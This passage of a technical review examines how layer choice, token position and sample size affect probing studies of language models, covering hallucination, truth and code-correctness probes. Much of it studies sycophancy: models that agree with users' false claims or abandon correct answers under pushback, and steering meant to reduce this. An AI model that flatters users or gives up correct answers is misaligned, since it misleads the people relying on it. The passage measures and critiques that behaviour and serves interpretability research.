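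Whether an error of 0.019 matters depends on the size of the difference being measured. Probes on a word's own tokens beat a baseline using only simple features of the word by 0.13 to 0.51 on the three letter tasks, so an error of 0.019 would change little there. But in the same study's test of whether a model encodes a word's last letter more clearly when the question comes before the word, the average difference was only 0.021, about the same size as the error.

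In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes to tell factual answers from hallucinated ones, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets with 4,135 to 20,000 examples. Nested cross-validation changed their AUROCs by at most 0.010. However, they appear to have re-run their own method, which averages the probes from the five best layers and so should be less affected by chance than a single layer. The figure therefore doesn't directly measure how much choosing a single best layer inflates its score. Still, chance could inflate that score only a little in these data, because the best single layer had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.941 for the middle layer and 0.918 for a layer picked at random.

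*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fixed the layer in advance, at about 44% of each model's depth, and afterwards compared it with nine other depths. It tested three models on three concepts: truthfulness, sentiment, and whether the model can produce a correct answer to a question. The evaluation sets had 1,000 to 4,000 examples. The AUROC at the preset layer was never more than 0.006 below that of the best depth tested.

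That gap includes any real advantage of the best-scoring layer as well as selection optimism, so it is only a rough upper bound on the optimism. If the best-scoring layer is truly at least as good as the preset one, selection can't, on average, have inflated its score by more than the gap.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used full nested cross-validation. Its probe predicts whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass the tests, using activations from before the model writes any code. The study covered 444 tasks and the last eight of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers. In each of 50 random splits, the inner loop chose a layer using 80% of the tasks, and the outer loop scored the probe at that layer on the other 20%. The average AUROC was 0.881.

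The choice of layer varied a lot between splits:

| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In a separate sweep, the layers' cross-validated AUROCs ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878. The choice of layer therefore hardly affects the score, and these results don't justify concluding that the model represents correctness at layer 30 in particular. The nested score of 0.881 is no lower than the best score in the sweep, so there is no sign of inflation. The comparison is loose because the two scores come from different splits and the probes in the sweep trained on fewer tasks.

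The study has larger sources of uncertainty than the choice among these eight layers. The best layers were near the shallow end of the range, so a better one may lie below layer 29. Di Cicco's 95% interval of ±0.008 describes how the average varies over splits of the same 444 tasks. For a new set of tasks, a standard approximation for the sampling error of an AUROC gives about ±0.035, based on 178 passes and 266 failures.

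*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found somewhat larger gaps. It tests whether activations contain information about a model's errors that its output confidence does not. It measures the correlation between a probe's score and the model's loss on each token (how badly the model predicted it), after controlling for output confidence and the length of the activation vector. Carmichael shortlisted four or five layers from a sweep with one random seed, then chose among them by the average over seven other seeds.

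When Carmichael re-scored the chosen layers on separate test data, the correlations for 12 models differed from the originals by 4.3% on average. The largest gap was 14.1%, in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where the correlation fell from 0.275 to 0.236. Nine of the 12 correlations fell, and the other three rose by at most 0.006. Selecting the best layer would produce mostly falls, but it may not be the only cause, because the test scores averaged three seeds instead of seven. Carmichael considers the largest gap consistent with the smaller number of seeds.

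Carmichael also argues that selection can't have mattered much because the scores of the top three layers in each model differed by less than 0.015. Choosing another of the three would have given nearly the same score, but that score could still be biased, since all three layers may have ranked highest partly by luck.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) probed 11 models for answer correctness and reported the AUROC at each model's best layer, which ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. The main text describes a check in which an inner loop selected both the layer and the number of dimensions to keep when compressing the activations. The reported bias is +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large. But the appendix on this check lists only numbers of dimensions, from 1 to 16, and compares the nested result with a probe that always used eight. The layer seems to have stayed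 the same throughout, so these figures probably don't measure the bias from choosing the best layer.

The two figures don't measure optimism from choosing the number of dimensions either, because eight was not chosen for having the best score. In GPT-2-Large, AUROC fell from 0.786 with five dimensions to 0.761 with eight, and this drop of 0.025 accounts for almost all of the −0.026. The best-layer scores that Cho and colleagues report may still be close to correct, given their 817 questions and high AUROCs, but this check is not evidence that they are.

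### A search over 1,089 locations

Robbani searched Mistral-7B for places where the distances between demographic groups match survey data, and got a very different result. The candidates were the 1,024 attention heads, the residual stream at 33 points, and the MLP outputs of 32 layers. The groups were 169 combinations of two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, divided into six types.

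Robbani re-estimated the best heads' scores by choosing the head using three prompt wordings and scoring it on a fourth. Robbani also chose the head using half of the groups and scored it on the other half, over 200 random splits.

| Type of group | Best head, all data | Held-out checks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.11–0.15 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.05–0.10 |
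| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.13–0.24 |

Selection optimism explains only part of the fall, because the scores in the first column come from activations averaged over four wordings, which are less noisy than activations from one. Wording mattered most for the types that involve race. The best head for race and religion scored 0.45 with one wording and 0.16 with another. Which head scored best for that type also changed from one random half of the groups to the next.

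There is fairly good evidence that a real match remains after the correction, but the original 0.45 greatly overstates it. In all six types, the best head on the real labels scored above the shuffled-label threshold of 0.34 to 0.46, though only narrowly for race and religion (p = 0.0155).

Comparing best scores can also mislead when one search covers more candidates than the other. For age and party, the best of 1,024 attention heads scored 0.74 and the best of 33 residual-stream layers scored 0.51. When Robbani applied the same held-out selection to both, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.39, so the gap shrank from 0.23 to 0.13. Robbani also searched 1,024 random projections of the residual stream, each with as many dimensions as a head. The best projection scored 0.42, which suggests that the heads' remaining advantage does not come from having more candidates.

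Robbani then tested where the model uses demographic information. The experiment replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer with those from a prompt about another group, and measured whether the model's answers moved towards that group's real answers. This was done one layer at a time, for all 32 layers and all six types. Each type had 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair, or 240 items, but the 20 items from a pair share the same two groups, so they are not independent.

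If we nevertheless treat the 240 items as independent, four of the six types have a significant effect, even after a correction for searching 32 layers. The effect is strongest at layer 11 for race and ideology, layer 1 for race and religion, layer 15 for age and party, and layer 8 for religion and party. If we instead treat the 12 pairs as independent, none of the four effects remains significant after the same correction. The best layer also changes in four of the six types, for example from layer 1 to layer 8 for race and religion.

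Only one of the four effects, the one for race and ideology, has firm support. Robbani had singled out layer 11 before the sweep, and a test at that layer alone was significant (p = 0.002). A paper that reported the results by item would also have named layers for the other three effects, without good evidence for any of them. Correcting for the number of layers wouldn't have prevented this, because the by-item analysis gets the number of independent units wrong.

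### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what they compare as well as in what they found.

| Study | Candidates per model | Data | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Character Information in Language Models* | 12 layers | about 800 examples per task | best layer with held-out choice | 0.001–0.019 (accuracy) |
| Lee and colleagues | all layers | 4,135–20,000 examples | ordinary with nested cross-validation | at most 0.010 (AUROC) |
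| *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* | 10 layers | 1,000–4,000 examples | best layer with preset layer | at most 0.006 (AUROC) |
| Carmichael | all layers, then a shortlist | over 300,000 tokens for a typical small model | validation with test data | 4.3% on average, at most 14.1% (correlation) |
| Robbani | 1,089 locations | 169 groups in six types | best head with held-out choice | 0.05–0.24 (correlation) |

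The most obvious difference, the number of candidates, explains only part of the greater inflation. With independent errors and equally good candidates, the expected excess for the best of 1,089 is less than 60% larger than for the best of 33. In Robbani's results, under the same held-out selection, the score of the best of the 33 residual-stream layers fell by 0.06 to 0.14, and that of the best of the 1,024 heads by 0.12 to 0.22. So even an ordinary layer sweep on these data would have been inflated far more than those in the other studies, although part of both drops reflects the change of wording.

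The small number of independent units probably matters more. Robbani's six types average 28 groups each. Twenty-eight groups give 378 pairwise distances, but each group appears in 27 of them, so one unusual group can shift many distances. The other studies had hundreds or thousands of words, tasks or answers.

*Character Information in Language Models* shows how misleading probe accuracy can be when the sample contains few words. An early version used only about 100 words and split the examples at random, so the same word could appear in both training and test data. A probe for a word's most frequent letter reached perfect accuracy at layer 2 of Qwen3-8B, its peak. When each word was kept in a single fold, accuracy fell to 0.358, barely above the 0.309 from always guessing the most common answer. With a pool of 6,000 words, the probe reached 0.845 on new words. The perfect score was too high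 and 0.358 was too low, both by much more than any error from choosing the layer.

A strong signal also limits inflation because the score varies less by chance. With 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.005 at a true value of 0.95 and 0.013 at 0.5. Most of the hallucination, truthfulness and sentiment probes were above 0.95 at their best layers. In Robbani's study, the type with the weakest signal fell the most, though the falls didn't follow signal strength exactly.

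When a layer curve is flat, chance has more influence over which layer scores best, but picking the wrong layer does little harm because the others are nearly as good. The flat curves in these studies produced little inflation because the scores were precise. Flat curves with noisy scores would produce much more.

### What this means for two correlated concepts

Most of the studies with small differences decode one concept at a time, using large datasets and strong signals. Tests of whether a model separates two correlated concepts usually have less data and weaker signals.

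Suppose each of the 444 programs in Di Cicco's dataset also had a label for whether users approve of it, and that users approved of 90% of the 178 programs that pass. The stratified score for approval among the passing programs would compare 160 approved programs with 18 unapproved ones and have a standard error of 0.072. Even if the activations contained no information about approval beyond correctness, the best of eight layers would have an expected score of 0.60 if the layers' errors were independent, or 0.53 if they had a correlation of 0.9. The dataset would therefore be too small to learn much about approval, even though it gives a stable AUROC for correctness.

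Carmichael's study comes closest to testing separation, because it removes the part of the signal that a related quantity explains. In GPT-2, controlling for output confidence and vector length lowered the probe's correlation with loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60% of the correlation. An error of a given size matters more when less signal remains. The fall of 0.039 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B was 14% of that model's correlation, but would be 43% of the 0.091 that remained in Llama 3.2 3B.

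Other measures can vary across layers even when decoding scores are flat. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the AUROC for truthfulness in Gemma was 0.968 at layer 21 and 0.964 at layer 27. Steering, which adds the concept's direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, had an effect of 0.561 at layer 21 and 0.046 at layer 27.

The choice of layer could have reversed one of that study's conclusions. The study tested whether some other direction steers a model better than the difference-in-means direction. It selected the other direction on one part of the data and counted a success only if that direction was at least 10% better on another part, with a statistically reliable difference. For truthfulness, 9 of 30 combinations of model and layer succeeded, including at least one in each of the three models, but none were at the preset layers. A researcher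 who picked the layer for each model after seeing these results could have reported that the two directions differ in all three models, a finding absent at the preset layers. Selecting the direction on separate data does not prevent this, because the layer is also chosen.

Nested cross-validation also estimates performance only on new examples of the same kind. Lee and colleagues built their hallucination direction from ready-made pairs of factual and hallucinated answers, and a probe at the best layer had an AUROC of 0.943 on such pairs. On answers the model had written itself, the direction had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. Similarly, two concepts that look separate under nested cross-validation may not look separate in another dataset.

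Researchers could apply nested cross-validation to the stratified score, choosing the layer by that score in the inner loop. This would remove the upward bias from selecting the best layer, but the estimate would still be noisy. In the 1,000-answer example, each of five test folds would contain only ten correct answers that users dislike. The average over the folds would have a standard error of about 0.043, so a true score of 0.56 would be hard to distinguish from 0.5.

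## Layer-by-layer comparisons of related concepts: sycophancy, agreement and truth

Whether two concepts look the same or separate can depend on the layer, both because of sampling noise and because the relation between the concepts can change with depth. Two researchers with unlimited data could therefore probe different layers of one model and reach opposite conclusions. The best-documented cases involve sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users even when that makes their answers less accurate.

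### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues asked whether a model represents agreement with a false claim differently from agreement with a true one. In their prompts, a user proposes an answer to a simple question, such as 18 − 12, and asks what the model thinks. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User's claim is right | genuine agreement | incorrect disagreement |
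| User's claim is wrong | sycophantic agreement | correct disagreement |

The questions came from nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts. The researchers kept a question only if the model, with no user pressing it, answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples. Otherwise, a model that agreed with a false claim might simply not know the right answer. The researchers then computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind of agreement at every layer, using activations from the end of the response.

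In their main model, Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the two directions changes greatly with depth:

| Layers | Cosine | What a report on these layers alone would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | about 0.99 | The model has one direction for agreement |
| 25 | about 0.07 | Sycophantic and genuine agreement have separate, nearly perpendicular directions |
| 30 onwards | moderately higher again | The two directions partly overlap |

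Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same early overlap and the same split in the middle layers.

The AUROCs also change with depth, from about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5–15 to above 0.97 in layers 20–30. They measure how well each direction ranks its own kind of agreement above all other responses, including disagreements. A direction that detects agreement but can't distinguish the two kinds could match the lower scores, so those scores don't establish separation. If the four outcomes are equally common, two-thirds of the comparisons for sycophantic agreement are with disagreements, and such a direction ranks all of these correctly. The other third are with genuine agreement and end in ties, which count as half, so the AUROC would be 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.83.

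Sorting responses into categories showed that the directions in layers 5–20 of Llama-3.3-70B separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly, but identified the right kind of agreement only 53% of the time. In layers 65–80, they did so 93% of the time. Distinguishing between kinds of agreement works like a stratified score, because it holds agreement constant.

The cosine of 0.07 is harder to interpret than it looks. When a model agrees, the only difference between the sycophantic and the genuine case is whether the answer is right. Suppose that the model adds a vector a to its activations when it agrees and a perpendicular vector c when its answer is correct, and has no dedicated signal for sycophancy. With the four outcomes equally common, the difference-in-means directions are

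sycophantic agreement = ⅔(a − c)
genuine agreement = ⅔(a + c)

and their cosine is

(|a|² − |c|²) / (|a|² + |c|²)

The cosine depends only on the relative strength of the two signals. It is 0.99 if the correctness signal c is 7% as long as the agreement signal a, and 0.07 if c is 93% as long. The curve in Qwen3-30B could therefore come from a correctness signal that is almost absent in early layers, roughly matches the agreement signal at layer 25 and then weakens relative to it. A single agreement direction still can't explain the middle layers. But a cosine near zero may only mean that the two signals are equally strong. The model could represent them just as separately at a layer where the cosine is 0.5.

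The result for praise of the user was more stable across layers. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with the directions for both kinds of agreement at every layer, so any choice of layer would lead to the same conclusion. The researchers had added praise to responses whether or not the model agreed, which kept the praise and agreement labels uncorrelated.

### What steering adds

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered with each direction to see whether it changed only the intended behaviour. The effects first appeared around layer 20, after the directions had begun to diverge. In Qwen3-30B, steering with the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest change in another behaviour averaged 1.0 point.

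They also counted the layers at which steering was selective, meaning that it moved the target behaviour by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as any other behaviour. The share of selective layers ranged from 11% for praise in Qwen3-4B to 63% for praise in Llama-3.1-8B, so a test at one arbitrary layer could easily have missed the effect.

However, these experiments can't rule out a single agreement direction. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. Adding a general agreement direction could therefore change much only on false claims, and subtracting it could change much only on true ones. The researchers added the sycophantic direction and subtracted the genuine one, so one shared direction would have produced the same apparently selective results.

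A second experiment avoids this problem. It used 2,451 harder prompts based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Without steering, the model agreed with a false claim in 49.8% of responses and with a true claim in 6.2%, so both rates had room to rise. Adding the sycophantic direction raised the first rate by 2.9 points and the second by 0.1. Adding the genuine direction raised them by 0.9 and 2.9 points. The effects are small, but a single agreement direction would not produce this pattern. A combination of agreement and correctness signals could produce it, because a − c pushes the model towards agreement and away from correct answers, and these effects cancel when the user's claim is true.

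This experiment steered at layer 46, much later than the layer with the lowest cosine. Results were more mixed in longer conversations where the user's false belief was only implied. The sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction, but both made it change its position more often by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10 more times).

### Factual and opinion sycophancy

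Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In each conversation, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the model disagrees, and the user pushes back. The model's next reply is sycophantic if it gives in. For each type of conversation and each of two models, the researchers collected 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic replies, then tested how well probes trained on one type worked on the other.

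| Model | Probe trained on | AUROC on factual | AUROC on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| | opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| | opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| | both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two types in much the same way, while Llama represents them more separately. The drops in Llama are too large to be noise. With about 100 test examples per split, the standard error of an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.7 is roughly 0.05, and averaging over five random splits reduces it somewhat.

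But the tables don't show which layer produced these scores, although the researchers trained probes at every layer. The other evidence comes from layers chosen in different ways. For steering, the researchers chose the layer with the strongest effect in the middle third of each model, which was layer 18 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama. The cosine between the two steering directions was 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. The activation plots use the final layer.

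The three kinds of evidence may therefore reflect different stages of processing. If factual and opinion sycophancy converge and diverge with depth, as the two kinds of agreement do, part of the difference between Gemma and Llama could come from comparing different layers. Plotting transfer and cosine similarity at every layer of both models would test this.

The steering results do fit the proposed difference. In Gemma, the two directions had similar effects. Factual sycophancy changed by 68 points with the factual direction and 64 with the opinion direction, while opinion sycophancy changed by 80 points with the opinion direction and 82 with the factual one. In Llama, opinion sycophancy changed by 59 points with the opinion direction but only 19 with the factual one. Factual sycophancy changed by 22 points with the factual direction and 11 with the opinion direction, so even the matching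 direction had a fairly weak effect.

A more basic difficulty is that each model wrote its own replies, and sycophantic replies often use telltale phrases such as "You're right to push back." A text-only baseline shows how much wording alone can explain. Baez and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies, without any activations, and compared it with the probes:

| Model and type | Text-only AUROC | Probe AUROC |
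|---|---|---|
| Gemma, factual | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama, factual | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The probes add little information beyond the text, especially in Gemma. Gemma may use the same phrases when it gives in on facts and on opinions, while Llama may use different ones. Training the text-only classifier on one type of sycophancy and testing it on the other would show whether it transfers in the same pattern as the probes. If it does, the transfer table would be weak evidence that the two models represent sycophancy differently.

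A probe could distinguish factual from opinion sycophancy with an AUROC of 1.00 in both models. In another control, probes could also tell the two datasets apart when the model had not been sycophantic, with AUROCs of 0.99 in Gemma and 1.00 in Llama. The difference between a conversation about facts and one about opinions is enough to explain the separation, so the first result does not show that the two kinds of sycophancy are separate concepts.

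The success of the probe trained on both types also does not show that Llama has one shared signal, because a probe could add the directions of two perpendicular signals together and detect either. Poor transfer and good joint training are compatible with either one shared signal or two perpendicular ones.

The researchers also found that steering Llama with two directions at separate strengths reduced sycophancy more than steering with one combined direction, to 9% instead of 11% for facts and to 7% instead of 14% for opinions. These are the lowest rates found in each search, and the search over two strengths could try many more settings, so some of the improvement, particularly the 2-point gain on facts, may come from choosing the best result among more settings.

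### Sycophancy and truth

Studies also appear to disagree about whether sycophancy and truth share an internal representation. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike et al., 2026) reports limited overlap and concludes that the two involve related but distinct mechanisms. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the same attention heads carry a "this statement is wrong" signal in both settings. The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

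| | Genadi and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy label | The model drops a correct answer after the user doubts it | The user proposes a wrong answer, whatever the model then does |
| Comparison | A truthfulness direction from earlier work | True and false statements |
| Models compared | Gemma-3-4B | 12 models, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters |
| Shared top heads | 32% of the top 32 | 40–87%, with a cut-off that depends on model size |
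| Direction from | Weights of a trained probe | Difference-in-means |
| Cosine within heads | −0.22 on average | 0.43–0.81, averaged over the top 20 heads |

The most important difference between the two studies is in their labels. Pandey probes the model at the last token of the prompt, before it has replied, and compares wrong user claims with right ones. This contrast captures whether the model represents a claim as wrong. Genadi and colleagues label examples by what the model did, so their probes can respond to whether it gives in. Both studies could be right if a model used one signal to detect errors everywhere and a different one to determine whether it goes along with them.

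The gap between the cosines is also smaller than it looks. In the first study, a sycophantic reply ends in a false answer, while the truthfulness direction points towards true answers. If both directions keep these signs, a fully shared signal would give a cosine of −1, so −0.22 indicates slight overlap, not opposition. In Pandey's study, both directions point towards falsehood, so a fully shared signal would give +1.

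How the directions are found explains more of the gap. Pandey found that the weights of trained probes for sycophancy and falsehood had a cosine of about 0.1, even though the difference-in-means directions were clearly aligned. Ying and colleagues also found plain cosines near zero between probes that transferred almost perfectly, for example from definitions to empirical facts (AUROC 0.99). The −0.22 is therefore weak evidence that sycophancy and truth are distinct.

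Both studies also intervened on the model. Genadi and colleagues found that steering Gemma towards truthfulness improved its accuracy but not its rate of abandoning correct answers, while steering against sycophancy lowered that rate. But in their main steering comparison, the rate fell only from 40.7% to 34.4%. These percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean the model abandoned 31 of 90 initially correct answers instead of 35 of 86. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

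Pandey found a much larger effect. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, again without a matching change in accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69% to 70%. The direction of the effect varied between models. In Qwen3-8B, which initially agreed with every false claim, switching off the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points.

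### Cosines and transfer across layers

Shared heads don't guarantee a shared direction, because one head can write different vectors in different contexts. Pandey therefore also measured the cosine between sycophancy and falsehood in the residual stream. At late layers of six models it ranged from 0.44 to 0.73. To find out how much alignment could arise without any real relation, Pandey shuffled the labels 500 times and recomputed the cosine:

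| Model | Observed cosine | 95th percentile with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The shuffled-label thresholds are far above zero because activations vary mostly along a few dimensions, and directions from shuffled labels tend to align with those dimensions too. A cosine of 0.44 in Llama is therefore only slightly above what shuffled labels can produce, while 0.52 in Qwen3-8B is well above it.

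In the full layer curves, alignment peaks at 50–80% of each model's depth. Pandey plots all six models' curves against a single shuffled-label band from Gemma. The thresholds in the table range from 0.30 to 0.50, so Gemma's band is a poor guide to whether the other models' curves are unusually high.

Transfer follows a different pattern. Pandey used the cosine curves to choose a fixed probe layer, at 85% of depth in every model. At that layer, probes trained on right and wrong user claims distinguished true from false statements with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model with the highest cosine in the table. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.83 at layer 22. In a separate experiment on training against sycophancy, its score before that training was 0.67 at layer 14, which is at about 54% of depth and inside the range where cosines peak. Depending on the layer, a researcher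 could report good or mediocre transfer for the same pair of concepts in the same model.

Ying and colleagues found much weaker transfer in the other direction. Their probes for ordinary truth scored 0.62 on sycophantic answers in the chat version of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. Pandey attributes the difference to features that trained probes pick up besides the shared signal. That explanation is doubtful, because Pandey's own successful probes were also logistic regressions trained on the residual stream.

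A more likely reason is that the datasets test different things. In Ying and colleagues' data, the model agrees with the user in both halves of each pair, but the user's answer matches the model's original answer in only one. The probe therefore has to distinguish two kinds of agreement, as in the comparison of sycophantic and genuine agreement, rather than true and false claims in the prompt.

The poor transfer also complicates the idea that sycophantic and genuine agreement differ only by a correctness signal. If that signal were the same one that distinguishes ordinary true statements from false ones, truth probes should detect it. A probe trained on the sycophancy data scored above 0.95 at the layer where the truth probes were applied, so the information was present, but mostly outside the direction the truth probes had found. The signal may be narrower than general truth, for example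 whether the model's answer conflicts with the one it would otherwise have given.

Ying and colleagues' choice of layer did not favour this result. They picked layer 33 of the 70-billion-parameter model without using the sycophancy data, because truth probes transferred best there among five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. But that layer need not also be the best for transfer to sycophancy. In most of their models, transfer between truth and sycophancy peaked twice, once in the middle layers and once near the end.

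The full curves give firmer support to another of their findings, that truth probes worked better on sycophancy in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, than in their chat counterparts. The AUROC was 0.74 in both Llama base models, and the base models' advantage held across layers, so it doesn't depend on having chosen layer 33. In two Qwen models, though, the advantage appeared only after the researchers increased the probe's regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

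### Truth directions at different depths

Truth does not have a single direction that stays the same across a model's layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer on nine kinds of true and false statements. Some required only knowing which country a city is in, while others required arithmetic or counting how many cities in a list belong to a country.

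In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for simple facts were nearly perfect by layer 4. Probes for arithmetic improved much later, and at layer 12 the AUROC for one-operation sums was only about 0.65. By layer 25, the one-operation probe transferred to factual statements with an average AUROC of 0.96. Comparing the probes at layer 12 might make arithmetic and factual truth look separate, when the model has probably not finished computing the arithmetic by that layer.

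Earlier studies chose a layer using the ratio of the distance between true and false examples to the spread within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, so a layer chosen for one task may not suit another.

Negation produced a more extreme change. The researchers trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4–10 the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false negated statement above every true one, but in the middle layers they transferred well. Depending on the layer, a researcher could conclude that truth has opposite directions in the two kinds of sentence, the same direction, or, near the crossover where the AUROC passes 0.5, unrelated directions.

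Poulis and colleagues traced this to two directions, one that tracks truth in all sentences and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who studied layer 12, had proposed in 2024 that models represent truth in a two-dimensional space made up of these directions. That layer now looks like a midpoint in a transition rather than representative of the whole model.

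Probes for simple facts scored almost perfectly on the training task both at layer 7 and in the middle layers, but only the middle-layer probes also worked on negated statements. Choosing a layer by AUROC on affirmative statements alone would have missed this difference.

### Distinct directions or noisy estimates

If the cosine between two directions is low at one layer and high at another, their relation may really have changed, as these studies suggest, or the directions may have been estimated less precisely at the first layer, since noise pulls cosines towards zero. Shuffling the labels shows how high the cosine can be when there is no real relation. To claim that two directions are different, a researcher also needs to know how high the cosine between their estimates would be if they were the same.

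Split-half reliability provides that reference. The researcher divides the examples for one concept into two halves, computes a direction from each, and takes the cosine between them. Scherbakov and colleagues did this for 1,036 concepts, and when they split their full set of 1,000 stories on each side, the cosine was typically 0.994 to 0.995. Their eight-story directions were far less reliable despite good AUROCs, so a high AUROC does not show that a direction is reliable.

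For two correlated concepts, such as correctness and approval, the check works as follows at each layer:

1. Split the examples into two halves, keeping related examples together.
2. Compute a correctness direction and an approval direction in each half.
3. Take the cosine between the two correctness directions, and between the two approval directions.
4. Take the cosine between correctness in one half and approval in the other, in both combinations, and average them.
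5. Divide the result of step 4 by the square root of the product of the two cosines from step 3.

Using different halves in step 4 prevents errors in the same examples from affecting both directions. The following table uses invented numbers.

| Layer | Correctness with itself | Approval with itself | Correctness with approval | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
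| 20 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The raw cosine between the two concepts is 0.30 at both layers. At layer 2, this is about as high as it could be given the low cosines between estimates of the same concept's direction, so there is no evidence that the concepts differ. At layer 20, both directions are estimated reliably, so a cosine of 0.30 shows that the concepts have different directions. When the same-concept cosines are as low as at layer 2, the corrected cosine between concepts is very uncertain, and it is safer to treat that layer as uninformative.

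This check would make several of the results above easier to interpret. Pandey's cosine of 0.44 in Llama-3.1-8B could mean that sycophancy and falsehood overlap only partly, or that they overlap almost completely but 200 prompt pairs per task were too few to estimate the directions well. The −0.11 that Baez and colleagues found in the same model is also ambiguous, especially because steering with the factual direction had a weak effect even on factual sycophancy.

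High split-half reliability doesn't rule out shared quirks of a dataset, because both halves have the same format and wording. Comparing directions from different datasets is a stricter test. At layer 30 of Llama-3.3-70B, Vennemeyer and colleagues found a cosine of 0.68 between directions from arithmetic and directions from general factual claims. This is well below 1, although the AUROC was at least 0.97 on both datasets, but far above the cosine of 0.07 between sycophantic and genuine agreement at layer 25 of Qwen3-30B. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models, but it makes noise or differences between datasets an unlikely explanation for the separation in the middle layers.

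## Token-position comparisons: how the place of reading changes the result

At a single layer, two concepts can look the same when read at the end of a question and different when read in the middle of the answer. Some studies read each concept at a different token, so a difference between their directions may come from the concepts, the tokens or both.

### What an activation can contain at each token

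An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Connecticut, the model answers "Hartford", and the user writes "Perfect, thanks". At the end of the question, a correctness probe can only predict whether the model will answer correctly. At "Hartford" the answer exists, but a probe can still only predict the user's approval. At "thanks" a probe can detect approval from the user's words, though nothing in the text confirms that the answer is correct. A researcher who probed for correctness at "Hartford" and approval at "thanks" would probably find two very different directions, even if the model had no separate representation of approval when it wrote the answer.

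Chat models also receive template tokens, which mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. These tokens are the same for every prompt, so if their activations differ between two prompts, the difference must have come from earlier tokens through attention. The model predicts the first word of its reply at the last template token, which makes this a natural place to find information about the reply. That information takes some layers to arrive, so the layer curve at a template token may rise later than the curve at a word in the request.

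| Where the probe reads | What it can draw on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last instruction token | the whole request | also reflects which word or punctuation mark happens to come last |
| Last prompt token | the request and the template | mixes the request's content with the start of the coming reply |
| Exact answer token | the request and the reply up to its key word | someone has to find the key word in every reply |
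| Last token of the reply | the request and the whole reply | the signal may have weakened since the key word |
| Average over tokens | every token included | dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry |
| Maximum over tokens | the highest-scoring token | longer texts have more chances of a high score by accident |

### Harmfulness and refusal

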